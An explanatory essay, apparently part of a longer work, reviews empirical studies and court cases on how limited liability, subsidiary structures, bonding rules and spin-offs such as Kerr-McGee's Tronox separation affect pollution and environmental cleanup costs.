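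Akey and Appel measured each release as the natural logarithm of one plus the number of pounds, so the percentages in the first two rows don't show how much the total weight of emissions rose. On this scale, going from nothing to 1,000 pounds counts ten times as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, and the ground release was zero in well over four-fifths of the records. Much of the result could therefore come from plants that started to put a chemical into the ground. The share of records with any ground release rose by about 0.8 percentage points, although this estimate is only marginally significant. If each new release was 2,050 pounds, the median for chemicals released into the ground, the new releases would account for about three-quarters of the largest full-sample estimate. Akey and Appel found similar results when they added 1,000 pounds instead of one before taking logarithms, so some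 increase seems secure, but its size in pounds is less certain.

Pollution seems to have increased because plants did less to prevent it. Plants had reported changes to their production process in about 5% of records, and that share fell by roughly 0.8 percentage points. One such change, at a battery manufacturer, was a better conveyor system that stopped cobalt from being lost. Improvements to routine practices, such as maintenance schedules and record keeping, did not decline. Process changes often require new equipment, so they are the measures a parent would be most likely to cut if it no longer expected to pay for a cleanup. However, the data record only whether a plant reported a measure, not how much it spent.

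Greater production could also have raised emissions, but neither output nor employment changed noticeably. Akey and Appel suggest that abatement and cleanup costs are often fixed, so a plant relieved of them has little reason to produce more. The result fits Shavell's prediction that firms with limited assets take too little care. His other prediction, that such firms take up activities they should avoid, would apply to opening new plants, which these tests do not examine.

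Shavell's reasoning also implies that protecting the parent should matter only if the subsidiary might be unable to pay. A subsidiary with ample funds pays for its own cleanup under any of the three tests. Akey and Appel divided the plants by a credit score that reflects how promptly a business pays its suppliers. Emissions rose and abatement fell only at plants with below-average scores. The effects were also larger if the parent was closer to financial distress or already had cleanup obligations. Akey and Appel advise caution about these comparisons because the plants in each pair of groups also differ in other ways.

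The ruling may also have made subsidiaries less able to pay. The share of subsidiaries with a high-risk credit score rose by about one percentage point, from an average of 4.3%, though one of the two estimates for the full sample isn't statistically significant. Akey and Appel suggest that parents may have had more reason to leave their subsidiaries thinly funded. That is plausible, but a high-risk score reflects slow payment of bills, which doesn't show that a parent took money out. They also didn't find a reliable increase in the number of subsidiaries that closed.

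Investors appear to have valued the protection. In the week or two after the Court heard oral arguments in March 1998, parents with more of their plants in the affected circuits earned stock returns about one percentage point higher than other parents. Returns showed no such difference when the Court announced its decision in June, perhaps because investors had already guessed the outcome from the judges' questions. The March difference is also undetectable over the first few days, and over longer periods other news is more likely to have affected returns.

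### How well the result holds up

A regional boom or a change in local attitudes to pollution could have raised emissions in the affected circuits at about the same time as the ruling. To check this, Akey and Appel looked at plants without a parent company in the same circuits, which gained no protection from the ruling. Their emissions did not rise. This is probably the most persuasive check, because most local explanations would apply to both kinds of plant. Emissions in the two groups of circuits had also followed similar paths before 1998. The result held when they left out each circuit in turn, and when they compared only neighbouring states on either side of a boundary between the two groups.

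Akey and Appel checked whether parents had just moved chemical use from comparison plants to plants where they had gained protection, which would raise emissions at the protected plants without raising the total. When they added up each chemical across all of a parent's plants, the results were similar to the original ones. When they added up emissions by parent and industry, the estimates fell by about half but remained statistically significant. They attribute the drop to this cruder method, which counts many unaffected plants as affected. Plants also did not report lower releases into air or water, so they had probably not just diverted that waste into the ground.

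The abatement result is more open to question. In 1997, plants in the circuits with broader tests reported process changes in 7.7% of records, compared with 6.1% in the other circuits. If the threat of liability had encouraged parents to invest, we would expect this gap before the ruling and a narrower one after it. But the gap could also have narrowed because plants that had already made more improvements had fewer left to make.

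At a conference, Sussman (2019, *Discussion*) called the study carefully executed but questioned its interpretation. He conjectured that legislators and regulators, who understood the problem well, might have responded to the ruling after the study period. If they did, pollution may have fallen again, and the estimates would describe a temporary effect. Akey and Appel's method could test this with later data. Sussman's conjecture does not challenge their finding for the years up to 2003, but it is a good reason not to assume that the effect is as large today.

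Sussman also pointed out that a polluter without a parent company can leave cleanup costs unpaid too. He therefore suggested remedies that would apply to any polluter, including compulsory insurance for environmental damage and a rule that cleanup debts be paid before all others. Regulators could also have the power to close a plant whose equity is too small to pay for its cleanup. These remedies would make the company able to pay, so courts would have less need to hold its owners liable.

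### Where chemical groups place their polluting sites

Lee and Bansal studied where in a corporate group the polluting work takes place. In a large group, the parent often owns subsidiaries that own further subsidiaries. In 2013, Dow Chemical had 33 US subsidiaries in five layers, and the parent directly owned 124 US sites.

Lee and Bansal argue that a plant lower in the corporate hierarchy is a smaller threat to the parent. Someone with a claim against a subsidiary that can't pay may have to work upwards through several companies, possibly in several states, to find one that can. It's also harder to prove that a distant parent took part in running the plant. About 30% of the subsidiaries in their sample also had names quite different from the parent's, which may protect the parent's reputation.

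The study uses 2013 data on the 67 largest chemical manufacturing groups with American headquarters. Its main analysis covers 7,400 business establishments, each a single physical location such as a factory, warehouse or office. A site counts as pollution-intensive if it had to report to the Toxics Release Inventory. The table covers all sites with ten or more employees, including a few later dropped because of missing data.

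| Position of the site | Sites | Pollution-intensive sites | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly under the parent | 3,425 | 434 | 12.7% |
| First layer of subsidiaries | 3,061 | 527 | 17.2% |
| Second layer | 791 | 141 | 17.8% |
| Third layer | 181 | 23 | 12.7% |
| Fourth layer or lower | 64 | 15 | 23.4% |

The share is generally higher among subsidiaries than at the parent, but it doesn't rise steadily from layer to layer. After accounting for a site's size, age, industry and surroundings, among other things, Lee and Bansal estimated that a typical site directly under the parent had a 14.4% chance of being pollution-intensive. This estimated chance rose with each layer, to 20.8% in the fourth.

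Still, about 84% of the pollution-intensive sites were directly under the parent or one layer below it, and 38% had no subsidiary between them and the parent. A parent has no limited liability for sites it owns directly, so these groups had left much of their hazardous work unprotected.

Akey and Appel may also have underestimated the ruling's effect on plants owned by subsidiaries. The inventory lists the highest-level company that owns at least half of the voting shares, which doesn't show whether a separate subsidiary owns the plant. If their sample included many plants that the parent owned directly, the ruling changed nothing for those plants, and including them would have made the estimated effect smaller.

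Lee and Bansal acknowledge other possible reasons for the pattern besides protecting the parent. Groups may keep management near the top and production further down, or head offices may pay less attention to distant plants. To separate these explanations, they rated each state by its environmental spending per person and its inspections per manufacturing site. If groups want to protect their parents, the pattern should be stronger in stricter states, and it was. For parents based in strict states, the estimated chance that a site was pollution-intensive rose from 14.3% directly under the parent to 33.6% in the fourth layer. For parents based in lenient states, it hardly changed from layer to layer. Strict rules in the site's own state also strengthened the pattern.

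These results make it less likely that the pattern comes only from the ordinary division between management and production. But the highest estimates rely on very few sites, since only 15 pollution-intensive ones were in the fourth layer or lower. With only 67 parent companies, those in strict states may also have been different kinds of company from those in lenient states. And data from a single year can't show how a plant ended up in a lower layer. A group that buys a chemical company and keeps it as a subsidiary will have polluting plants in a lower layer without having moved them there.

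A second analysis covered 1,186 pollution-intensive sites from 2010 to 2019. An additional layer between a site and its parent was associated with 39% higher toxicity-weighted emissions. The extra layer may not explain the increase, however, because companies often reorganise when they buy or sell businesses, and a new owner may also change what a plant produces.

### Running a subsidiary and creating one

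Akey and Appel found that when the ruling protected parent companies, their subsidiaries' plants reduced abatement and polluted more. This is good evidence that liability had influenced how parents ran their existing subsidiaries, but it doesn't show why the parents formed those subsidiaries. CPC formed its Muskegon subsidiary 15 years before Congress passed the Superfund law, so it can't have been trying to avoid liability under that law, though it may have had other liabilities in mind.

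Lee and Bansal's finding concerns where in a corporate group hazardous work is done. Groups have layers of subsidiaries for many reasons. According to research Lee and Bansal cite, American companies began to form more layers after a 1986 reform removed a tax on capital transfers from subsidiaries to parents. A group might then place polluting work in the lower layers to protect the parent, without having created them for that purpose.

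Moving an existing plant into a subsidiary would also only partly protect the parent. The Superfund law covers anyone who owned or operated a site at the time of the disposal, so the parent would still be liable for waste it left there before the move. The subsidiary would be responsible only for later pollution. A group therefore has more reason to use a subsidiary for a new plant than to move an old one, which may help explain why so many polluting sites remained directly under their parents.

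To find out whether parent companies created subsidiaries to avoid liability, researchers would need to know when each subsidiary was formed, when it took over its plants, and how much money it had. They could then check whether parents moved more hazardous work into thinly funded subsidiaries after 1998 in the circuits where the ruling had increased their protection. Akey and Appel did not track when subsidiaries were formed, and Lee and Bansal could not get figures for subsidiaries' assets because most of the companies were privately held.

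## Oil tankers and Texas wells, where operators had to prove they could pay

*Bestfoods* changed who had to pay for a cleanup when a subsidiary could not. Lawmakers can also try to make sure the company itself has the money, by requiring insurance, a bond or other proof of ability to pay before a hazardous activity starts. The oil industry has long faced such requirements. Tankers must meet them to enter American waters, and since 2002 Texas has applied them to every operator of oil and gas wells.

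### One ship, one company

Many tanker owners put each ship in a separate company. A creditor can ask a court to arrest a ship, which means holding it in port until the owner pays or provides security. In many countries, the creditor can instead have another ship with the same owner arrested. If every ship belongs to a different company, a claim against one can't easily reach the rest of the fleet. The arrangement also lets a bank lend against one ship without worrying about the debts of the others, and lets an owner sell a ship by selling its company. But it can leave the victims of an oil spill with little to collect, because the company's only asset may be the ship that sank.

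The *Erika* broke in two off Brittany in December 1999 and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. Its owner was Tevere Shipping, a Maltese company with no other ship. Two Liberian companies held Tevere's shares on behalf of an Italian businessman, Giuseppe Savarese. A separate Italian company managed the ship, and a Panamanian subsidiary of the French oil company Total had hired it for the voyage.

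An international convention directed victims' claims to the ship's registered owner, an arrangement lawyers call channeling, and protected most other parties, including charterers, unless they had acted recklessly. It also capped the owner's liability and required the owner to carry insurance up to the cap, which for the *Erika* was about €13 million. A fund financed by companies that receive oil by sea covered further losses, up to about €185 million in total, roughly half of what victims claimed.

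French authorities also prosecuted, and in 2008 a Paris court convicted Savarese and the head of the management company, along with the Italian society that had certified the ship as seaworthy and Total, which had inspected the ship carelessly. The court awarded victims about €190 million, and Total paid most of it. In 2012 France's highest court upheld the convictions and ruled that Total's conduct had been reckless, so the convention didn't protect it from damages. Tevere had nothing left to contribute, and the money came from compulsory insurance, the oil industry's fund and Total, a large company that had never owned the ship.

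### The Oil Pollution Act

The United States didn't join that convention. After the *Exxon Valdez* spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska in March 1989, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. The Act makes a ship's owner and operator, but not the cargo's owner, strictly liable for cleanup costs and damages.

The Act raised the liability limit for large tankers from $150 to $1,200 per gross ton, a measure of a ship's volume, with a minimum of $10 million. For a tanker of 100,000 gross tons, the limit rose from $15 million to $120 million. The Coast Guard adjusts the figures for inflation, and in 2023 it set the limit for large double-hulled tankers at $2,500 per gross ton or about $21.5 million, whichever is greater. A big spill can easily cost more than these limits. Jin and Kite-Powell (1999) estimated that a single large spill in a sensitive area could do billions of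 dollars of environmental damage.

Owners and operators lose the liability limit if they, their employees or their contractors caused the spill through gross negligence or wilful misconduct, or by breaking a federal safety, construction or operating rule. They also lose it if they fail to report the spill or refuse to help with the cleanup. States may set a higher limit or no limit, and most coastal states chose unlimited liability.

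A ship of more than 300 gross tons needs a certificate of financial responsibility from the Coast Guard to use American waters. The owner or operator gets one by showing enough insurance or wealth to pay up to the federal limit on liability. The certificate doesn't cover liability beyond that limit. An oil company that loses the protection of the limit may have to pay billions, but victims of a one-ship company can collect little more than the guaranteed amount, so unlimited liability adds almost nothing to what its owners stand to lose.

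Critics of the Act expected it to drive responsible carriers away. Intertanko, the trade association of independent tanker owners, warned Congress that single-ship companies with few assets would replace larger firms. President Bush expressed a similar worry when he signed the bill.

### Oil companies carried more of their own crude

Brooks (2002), in *Liability and Organizational Choice*, tested this prediction with Army Corps of Engineers records of crude oil shipped by water between American ports. The share carried by about 20 large oil companies, which he calls the majors, more than doubled in 1990 and stayed high, which is the opposite of what the critics expected.

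| Year | Crude shipped (million short tons) | Carried by the majors | Majors' share of shipments | Majors' share of US tanker capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 199.2 | 55.5 | 27.9% | 31% |
| 1989 | 181.8 | 52.4 | 28.8% | 31% |
| 1990 | 176.2 | 109.5 | 62.2% | 30% |
| 1993 | 147.5 | 99.4 | 67.4% | 34% |
| 1996 | 128.1 | 85.5 | 66.7% | 42% |

This also reversed a long trend, since refiners had relied more and more on independent carriers in the 1970s and 1980s. Brooks checked whether oil had moved from ships to pipelines or railways around 1990 and found little change. He also compared the United States with Britain, where liability for spills did not rise sharply. The majors' domestic tanker shipments in Britain grew by 12% in 1990 and fell back the next year, while in the United States they grew by 114%.

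The Act can't have caused the whole jump. Bush signed it on 18 August 1990. If the majors had carried 28.8% of the oil until then, they would have needed to carry about 119% of it for the rest of the year to reach 62.2%. The change must have begun earlier, perhaps because companies foresaw the Act or because several states had already toughened their own laws. It also wasn't a response to the new proof of funds, since the old, lower requirement remained in force until 1994.

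It is also odd that the majors doubled their shipments in a year when their share of tanker capacity didn't grow. Brooks's shipping figures record who operated a ship, not who owned it, so the majors may have taken over operating ships they had leased, or the records may only have changed which company they listed as operator. The majors' share of capacity rose later because independents left. Between 1990 and 1996, the majors' own fleet shrank by about an eighth, while the rest of the American fleet shrank by almost half.

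Brooks's explanation is that a carrier's inability to pay can also hurt the company that hires it. In his numerical example, an accident does 1,000 of damage. The oil company could pay this, but the carrier has only 500. Operating carefully costs an extra 8 and cuts the probability of an accident from 2% to 1%. The oil company would take this care, but the carrier would not.

If the oil company never has to pay for the carrier's accidents, the two firms together expect to earn 86 when the carrier does the work and 79 when the oil company does it, so hiring the carrier is more profitable. But a court may make the oil company pay what the carrier can't. This is a form of vicarious liability, which means liability for what someone else did. If the chance of having to pay exceeds 70%, the oil company does better with its own ships. If an accident does 2,000 of damage, the break-even chance drops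 to about 57%.

Brooks's own numbers don't support his inference that larger damages lead to less contracting out whenever there is any chance of vicarious liability. Because the carrier has only twice as many accidents as the oil company would, the break-even chance of vicarious liability never falls below 50%, however large the damage. If the chance is 30%, doubling the damage raises the gain from hiring the carrier from 4 to 8. The model therefore explains the shipping data only if the majors thought they were fairly likely to pay for a carrier's spill.

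They had some reason to think so. Florida made cargo owners liable for cleanup costs that the ship's owner or operator didn't pay, unless the ship met the state's financial security rules. Courts had sometimes held an oil company responsible for a contractor it controlled. Customers might also blame the company whose oil washed ashore, even if it wasn't legally liable. A Chevron shipping representative told Brooks that managing its own transport was the best way to reduce its liability risk, and ARCO also cited the benefits of owner control when it announced it would carry all its own oil.

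Although oil companies relied less on outside carriers, carrying oil within the group didn't necessarily expose the parent company to liability. Brooks reports that many companies moved their American shipping into separate subsidiaries, often with unrelated names. Exxon's shipping subsidiary, for example, became SeaRiver. Exxon cited the Act as one reason for the new name but denied that it was trying to avoid legal liability. Other companies left the business. According to Brooks, Ashland Oil sold its Great Lakes tankers in 1991 because of the changes in the law. Brooks's figures can't show whether the shipping subsidiaries had enough money to pay for a spill.

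Brooks's result also covers only domestic routes, and about two-thirds of that oil came from Alaska. Foreign independent tankers carried 70% of American oil imports, according to figures from 1993 that Jin and Kite-Powell cite. Van 't Veld and colleagues reported a rise in single-ship companies among ocean-going tankers in the American trade, so their finding and Brooks's can both be true.

Some shipowners delayed the new proof of funds by changing a ship's operator, which allowed the ship to apply under the old rules for another three years. The Coast Guard normally received about 124 new applications a month but received 615 in December 1994, and one application could cover a whole fleet.

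The average amount of oil spilled by tankers and tank barges fell from 3.8 million gallons a year in 1980–88 to 0.8 million in 1991–96. Inspections also became stricter and double hulls gradually came into use during those years, so it's hard to say how much liability or proof of funds contributed to the drop.

### Texas makes every operator post a bond

When an oil well stops producing, its operator is supposed to plug it, usually with cement, so that oil, gas and salty water don't leak into groundwater. Plugging costs money and brings in no revenue, so an operator with few assets may prefer to go out of business first. The well then becomes an "orphan" well, and the state has to plug it.

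Texas had required bonds from only some operators since 1991. In June 2001 the legislature extended the requirement to all of them, and the rule took effect in March 2002. Each operator had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, so the last ones complied in February 2003. An operator could deposit cash, provide a letter of credit from a bank, or buy a bond, under which an insurer promises to pay the state if the operator fails to clean up.

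The required bonds were modest, but many operators were tiny. An operator needed a bond of $25,000 for up to ten wells, $50,000 for 11 to 99, and $250,000 for 100 or more. McFarland notes in *RRC Sunset Review Part III* that the $25,000 figure dates from 1991. The smallest fifth of operators had annual revenue of less than about $27,000 in 2010 dollars, below the minimum bond of about $30,000 in the same dollars.

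Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the staggered renewals to study the effects of the bond requirement. The Texas Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas, had assigned each operator a renewal month that the operator couldn't change. Operators who renewed in different months were otherwise similar. Boomhower could therefore compare exits just before and just after March 2002, and compare the output of bonded and unbonded firms in the same month, when both faced the same oil price.

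The rule raised the share of firms leaving the industry by about five to seven percentage points in the year it took effect. The table gives Boomhower's estimates of the share that left each year, counted from March to February.

| Size of firm | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
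| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

We would expect this pattern if small firms had been relying on their inability to pay, but also if a bond were expensive for small businesses, even careful ones. The low exit rates in 2003 suggest that some of the firms that left in 2002 would have left soon anyway.

Firms' environmental records help distinguish these explanations. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), a summary of the study, explains that insurers set premiums according to an operator's finances and safety history. The small drillers with the worst environmental records left the market, so the bonds seem to have screened out at least some operators most likely to leave a mess.

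Most of the departing firms' wells kept producing. Among the smallest three-fifths of firms, 15.6% of leases (rights to produce oil or gas from a piece of land) changed operator in the year the rule took effect, compared with 9.0% in the surrounding years. For the more productive leases, the figures were 12.8% and 3.9%. Most of the production went to larger firms with better environmental records. Output at the smallest four-fifths of firms fell by about 5% when they became bonded, and some high-cost production stopped.

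The rule had its clearest effect on orphan wells. Firms leaving the industry abandoned about 16 wells a month before the rule and about three a month afterwards. Fewer firms were leaving by then, but that explains only part of the drop, because the number of orphan wells per lease held by departing firms also fell, from about 0.08 to 0.025. The improvement came after February 2003, when every departing firm had already posted a bond. Firms that left during the changeover instead of buying a bond had no bond at stake.

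Violations of water protection rules fell by a little under a quarter. The decline was among small firms, and large firms' violations hardly changed. Blowouts (uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well) fell by 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs, or by 51% when Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison. These results are less certain than the one for orphan wells because Boomhower measured both changes from June 2001, when the law passed, rather than from when firms had to be bonded. Operators may have cleaned up early to qualify for cheaper bonds, but something else could have changed that summer. He listed the other Texas oil and gas rules introduced in 2001 and 2002 and found them mostly procedural. The blowout figures are also state totals, so they can't show whether small firms caused the fall.

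None of this shows that large firms had moved their wells into small companies. Of the 10,489 operators, 1,175 were related to at least one other, and the results barely changed when Boomhower treated related operators as one firm. As far as the records show, most of the small operators were independent businesses. His results fit the undercutting in van 't Veld and colleagues' model better than deliberate separation by large firms, since thinly funded firms were a large part of the industry until they had to insure.

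The bond schedule did make it more expensive to split wells among companies, though. A group with 1,000 wells needed one $250,000 bond if a single company operated them all. If it divided them among 100 companies with ten wells each, it needed $2.5 million in bonds. A flat amount per well would have cost the group the same either way.

### Old wells and weak buyers

Texas's success with orphan wells did not last, or at least was not enough. Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow* (2026) reports more than 12,000 orphan wells in the state in April 2026, 37% more than a year earlier. One reason may be that bonds cover so little of the cost of plugging wells. Plugging one typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's 2026 summary *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. Ten wells would therefore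 cost $200,000 to $1.8 million, and a $25,000 bond would cover at most an eighth of that.

Other states have similar shortfalls. An older study, *Managing Environmental Liability*, compared required bonds with what 13 state agencies had spent plugging orphan wells, and in 11 of the states the bond was less than the average cost. A 2026 University of Michigan release, *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks*, describes state requirements as still often too low to make companies plug their wells. On federal land, the minimum bond for all of an operator's wells in one state is $500,000, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Federal Oil and Gas Bonding* (2026). That would pay for plugging 25 wells at the low end of the cost range and fewer than three at the high end, although regulators can ask for more from risky operators.

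TIPRO (2023), an association of Texas producers, replies that bonds were always meant to pay only part of the bill, with industry fees and taxes covering most of the rest. That is a fair answer to who pays for orphan wells, but the arrangement gives an individual operator little reason to plug its own wells, because the operator pays the same fees and taxes either way.

A low bond also makes it profitable to sell old wells to a company that can't afford to plug them. Suppose ten wells would cost $500,000 to plug. A company that expects to pay this will subtract it from what the wells are worth. A buyer with no other assets will subtract little more than its $25,000 bond, so it can offer up to $475,000 more and still profit. Under the Texas *Natural Resources Code*, a buyer can take over responsibility for plugging once it has, among other things, an approved bond covering the well.

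Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, examined such sales across the United States. They found that wells are often sold, and that low-revenue wells are especially likely to be sold and to go to firms with lower revenue. After a sale, wells produce about as much as similar unsold wells, but their owners are less likely to plug them.

The first part of this pattern may have an innocent explanation, which is that small firms with lower overheads can run a nearly exhausted well at a profit when a large firm can't. But that doesn't obviously explain why the buyers plug fewer wells if production is about the same. Sellers may also have chosen to sell the wells that were hardest to plug, which would make the effect of the sale look larger than it is. The results make it likely that sales leave more wells unplugged, but they don't show what any particular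 seller intended.

ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* describes how Remnant, an undercapitalized company, took over ageing oil fields in New Mexico in 2015. Remnant raised production briefly but filed for bankruptcy within four years, leaving 401 wells, only a few of which were still pumping. A company in that position rarely has much left to recover. "If the money is gone, the money is gone," a bankruptcy lawyer said of oilfield pollution in Haynes Boone's *A Small Oil Company Polluted Midland's Water Reserve* (2026).

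In the 2026 Resources for the Future interview *How Do Oil Wells Become Orphans*, Armitage recommended requiring adequate bonds from the start of a well's life. A well earns most of its revenue when it is young, so its first owner can afford the bond, and a later sale to a financially weak company would then do less damage. Raising bonds only on old wells could lead some struggling operators to abandon them sooner.

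### What bonds cost careful small firms

An insurer has to examine an operator's accounts and wells before it issues a bond, and this costs nearly as much for one well as for twenty. A careful firm with a single well may therefore pay far more for a bond than the harm it is likely to cause, or have to deposit the full amount in cash. In 2003 Texas legislators considered a bill that would have repealed parts of the new requirement. According to the Texas House Research Organization, the bill's supporters argued that many small producers couldn't get bonds at a reasonable price.

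Boomhower's figures put some bounds on the loss. Many good leases passed to other operators, so their oil was not lost even if a careful owner had to sell. He thinks the high-cost production that stopped may have done society more harm than good. But averages don't rule out that some careful, profitable firms left only because they couldn't get a bond, and the exits and transfers don't show how many did.

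Some of this cost comes from how Texas set the amounts. An operator with one well had to guarantee $25,000, while one with 1,000 wells had to guarantee $250 for each. Utah recently tied its requirements more closely to risk. Companies with more low-producing or at-risk wells must post larger bonds, while lower-risk operators can keep paying lower rates, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *States are taking action to stop future orphaned wells* (2026). This should help careful firms with productive wells. But small firms, at least in Texas, specialise in low-producing wells, so even a careful one could face the higher bond under a rule like Utah's.

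## Spin-offs and split companies that left liabilities behind

An oil company that sells old wells to a financially weak buyer sheds the cost of plugging them one lease at a time. Kerr-McGee, an Oklahoma oil company, tried to shed more than 70 years of liabilities at once by separating its oil and gas business from all its other past and present businesses. Johnson & Johnson later divided a subsidiary to deal with claims that its talcum powder caused cancer. Both companies already faced thousands of claims, so their creditors had legal remedies that people harmed by a newly formed company would lack.

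### What Kerr-McGee moved

Kerr-McGee began exploring for oil and gas in 1929. It later mined uranium, treated wood with creosote and made an ingredient of rocket fuel. By 2005 it had only two businesses left. Oil and gas made an operating profit of about $1.8 billion that year, and titanium dioxide, a white pigment, made $106 million. According to bankruptcy judge Allan Gropper's *Memorandum of Opinion, After Trial* (2013), the company was responsible for more than 2,700 environmental sites in 47 states and was spending over $160 million a year on cleanup. It had also settled about 15,000 injury claims over creosote and faced another 9,450.

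These liabilities made Kerr-McGee hard to sell. Anadarko, another oil company, considered buying it in 2002 but decided against it because of the cleanup costs. Kerr-McGee separated the businesses over the next few years.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2002 | The oil and gas subsidiaries go to a new holding company, which pays nothing for them. The old company keeps the liabilities. |
| 2005 | The group signs agreements that set the terms of the separation and backdates some of them to December 2002. |
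| November 2005 | The old company, now called Tronox, borrows $550 million and sells shares to the public. It hands about $762 million to Kerr-McGee and keeps $40 million in cash. |
| March 2006 | Kerr-McGee gives its remaining Tronox shares to its own shareholders. |
| August 2006 | Anadarko buys Kerr-McGee, now without the old liabilities, for more than $18 billion. |
| January 2009 | Tronox files for bankruptcy. |

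Bondholders, unlike people living near a creosote plant, had contracts that barred the old company from giving away most of its assets unless the recipient also took on the bond debt. The new holding company therefore took on that debt, about $2 billion, and the bondholders came through the separation unharmed.

Kerr-McGee promised to reimburse Tronox for up to $100 million of cleanup costs, but Gropper called the promise illusory. The reimbursement covered only half of the costs, and only after Tronox had spent $200,000 more than its existing reserve for a site. Tronox rarely had the cash to spend that much, and by March 2009 it had received less than $5 million. Tronox cut cleanup spending to about $90 million a year, which still consumed 95% of its 2007 earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation.

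### Intent to hinder or delay creditors

Fraudulent transfer law lets creditors recover property that a debtor has moved out of their reach, or its value. They can win by showing that the debtor meant to "hinder, delay, or defraud" them. An intent to hinder or delay is enough, so they don't have to prove deception. Tronox had disclosed to investors in its prospectus that the company would bear the old liabilities, but this disclosure was no defence.

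Kerr-McGee argued that it had separated the businesses so that investors could value each one properly. It believed its shares traded at a discount because oil analysts didn't understand chemicals. Gropper accepted this as a sound reason to separate the businesses, but it didn't explain why Tronox had to take all the old liabilities, including those from uranium mines and filling stations. In 2001 Kerr-McGee's investment bank, Lehman Brothers, had proposed dividing the liabilities in proportion to the assets, and the top managers had refused.

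Lehman's presentations had repeatedly listed escape from the liabilities as an advantage of a spin-off, but several of these references disappeared before the presentations reached the board. Gropper also found no sign that anyone had analysed whether Tronox could pay its old liabilities. An outside firm had issued an opinion that Tronox was solvent, but it had simply accepted management's figure for the uncertain liabilities.

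Few debtors admit such an intent, so judges may infer it from suspicious circumstances, known as badges of fraud. In Kerr-McGee's case, these included a transfer to an affiliate, existing claims against the company, and the transfer of most of its assets.

A company with large liabilities can lawfully sell its good businesses. Gropper contrasted Kerr-McGee with Keene, a company that faced asbestos claims. Keene sold businesses for fair prices, relied on independent opinions, and left the cash where creditors could reach it. It also dropped a plan to spin off a division for nothing after its lawyers advised against it unless the board believed Keene would have enough left to meet all its liabilities. In 2003 a court dismissed the challenge to Keene's sales. But a fair price is not a complete defence. In a 2008 case, the court found that the parent of the mining company ASARCO had acted with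 fraudulent intent even though it had paid fair value for the assets it took.

### Fair value and solvency

Creditors can also win without proving intent, by showing that the debtor received less than "reasonably equivalent value" for what it gave up and that it was already in poor financial condition or ended up there as a result. The law has three tests for poor financial condition, and creditors need to satisfy only one.

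| Test | Gropper's finding on Tronox |
|---|---|
| Did the debtor receive fair value? | No. It gave up about $17 billion and received about $2.6 billion. |
| Did its debts exceed its assets? | Yes. It had debts of $2.07 billion and assets of $1.22 billion. |
| Did it have too little capital for its business? | Yes. It had heavy debts, little cash, and liabilities that kept it from raising more money. |
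| Was it likely to be unable to pay its debts as they came due? | Kerr-McGee should have expected this, although the evidence did not show that Tronox was unable to pay in the short run. |

Kerr-McGee's best evidence that Tronox was solvent was that investors had bought $350 million of its unsecured bonds and about $225 million of its shares, which would have been foolish if they thought it was already insolvent. In an earlier case about a spin-off from Campbell Soup, the courts had relied on this kind of market evidence and found the new company solvent.

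Gropper gave the evidence less weight because the investors had relied on forecasts that Kerr-McGee had inflated and on a prospectus that omitted important liabilities, such as the EPA's claim for a creosote site in Manville, New Jersey. Companies that considered buying the whole pigment business had access to thousands of environmental documents and were more cautious. Ineos, a chemical company, was willing to bid $1.2 billion without the old liabilities but only $300 million with them, which implies it expected them to cost about $900 million.

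Kerr-McGee also cited a $1.3 billion offer from the investment firm Apollo, which had signed a draft contract. But Apollo wanted Kerr-McGee to cover $300 million of the environmental costs, and the two sides never reached an agreement.

The solvency finding depended on uncertain forecasts of cleanup costs over many years. The defence's environmental expert expected far lower costs than the creditors' experts. Even on his forecast, Tronox was insolvent by $55 million if future costs were discounted at 2.5% a year instead of the 5% he used. Gropper considered the expert's forecast unreasonably low and put the shortfall at $850 million.

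The court also had to decide whether to count claims that nobody had yet made. Gropper relied on a 2002 ruling about W.R. Grace, another company with asbestos liabilities. The judge in that case held that injury claims that emerged after a transfer could count as debts on the date it took place, even if the company had reasonably believed it was solvent. This rule matters for latent harm because a company whose workers have already inhaled asbestos can't treat them as future creditors just because they are not yet ill.

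### The time limit for suing

In Kerr-McGee's case, federal bankruptcy law covered only transfers made in the two years before the bankruptcy filing, but it also let Tronox use Oklahoma's fraudulent transfer law, which allows four years. Tronox filed on 12 January 2009, so the four years went back to January 2005. The share sale and the spin-off fell within that period, but the December 2002 transfer of the oil and gas subsidiaries did not.

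Kerr-McGee argued that the claim was too late because any harm to creditors had occurred in 2002. Gropper disagreed because the group hadn't completed the transfer until 2005 and couldn't backdate documents in a way that harmed outsiders. The group had also kept paying cleanup bills from a common pool until the share sale, so creditors had no unpaid judgment to enforce before then. Finally, he treated the steps from 2002 to 2006 as parts of a single plan.

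Otherwise, he warned, a company could move its assets, pay its creditors until the time limit expired, and only then complete the separation. He thought Kerr-McGee had "every reason" to want Tronox to survive at least that long.

The federal government had a separate claim with a six-year time limit. Even that limit, counted from December 2002, would have expired less than two weeks before Tronox's bankruptcy. The government preserved its claim by persuading Kerr-McGee in 2006 to sign an agreement pausing the time limit.

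Time limits therefore favour a company that can wait. If Tronox had survived until 2011 without any such agreement, every step of the separation would have fallen outside the four-year period.

### What Tronox's creditors received

In Tronox's bankruptcy, the commercial creditors took over the reorganised company and expected to recover at least 58% of what they were owed. The government agencies with environmental claims and the injured people accepted some cash and the proceeds of the lawsuit against Kerr-McGee, so they would have received little if the lawsuit had failed.

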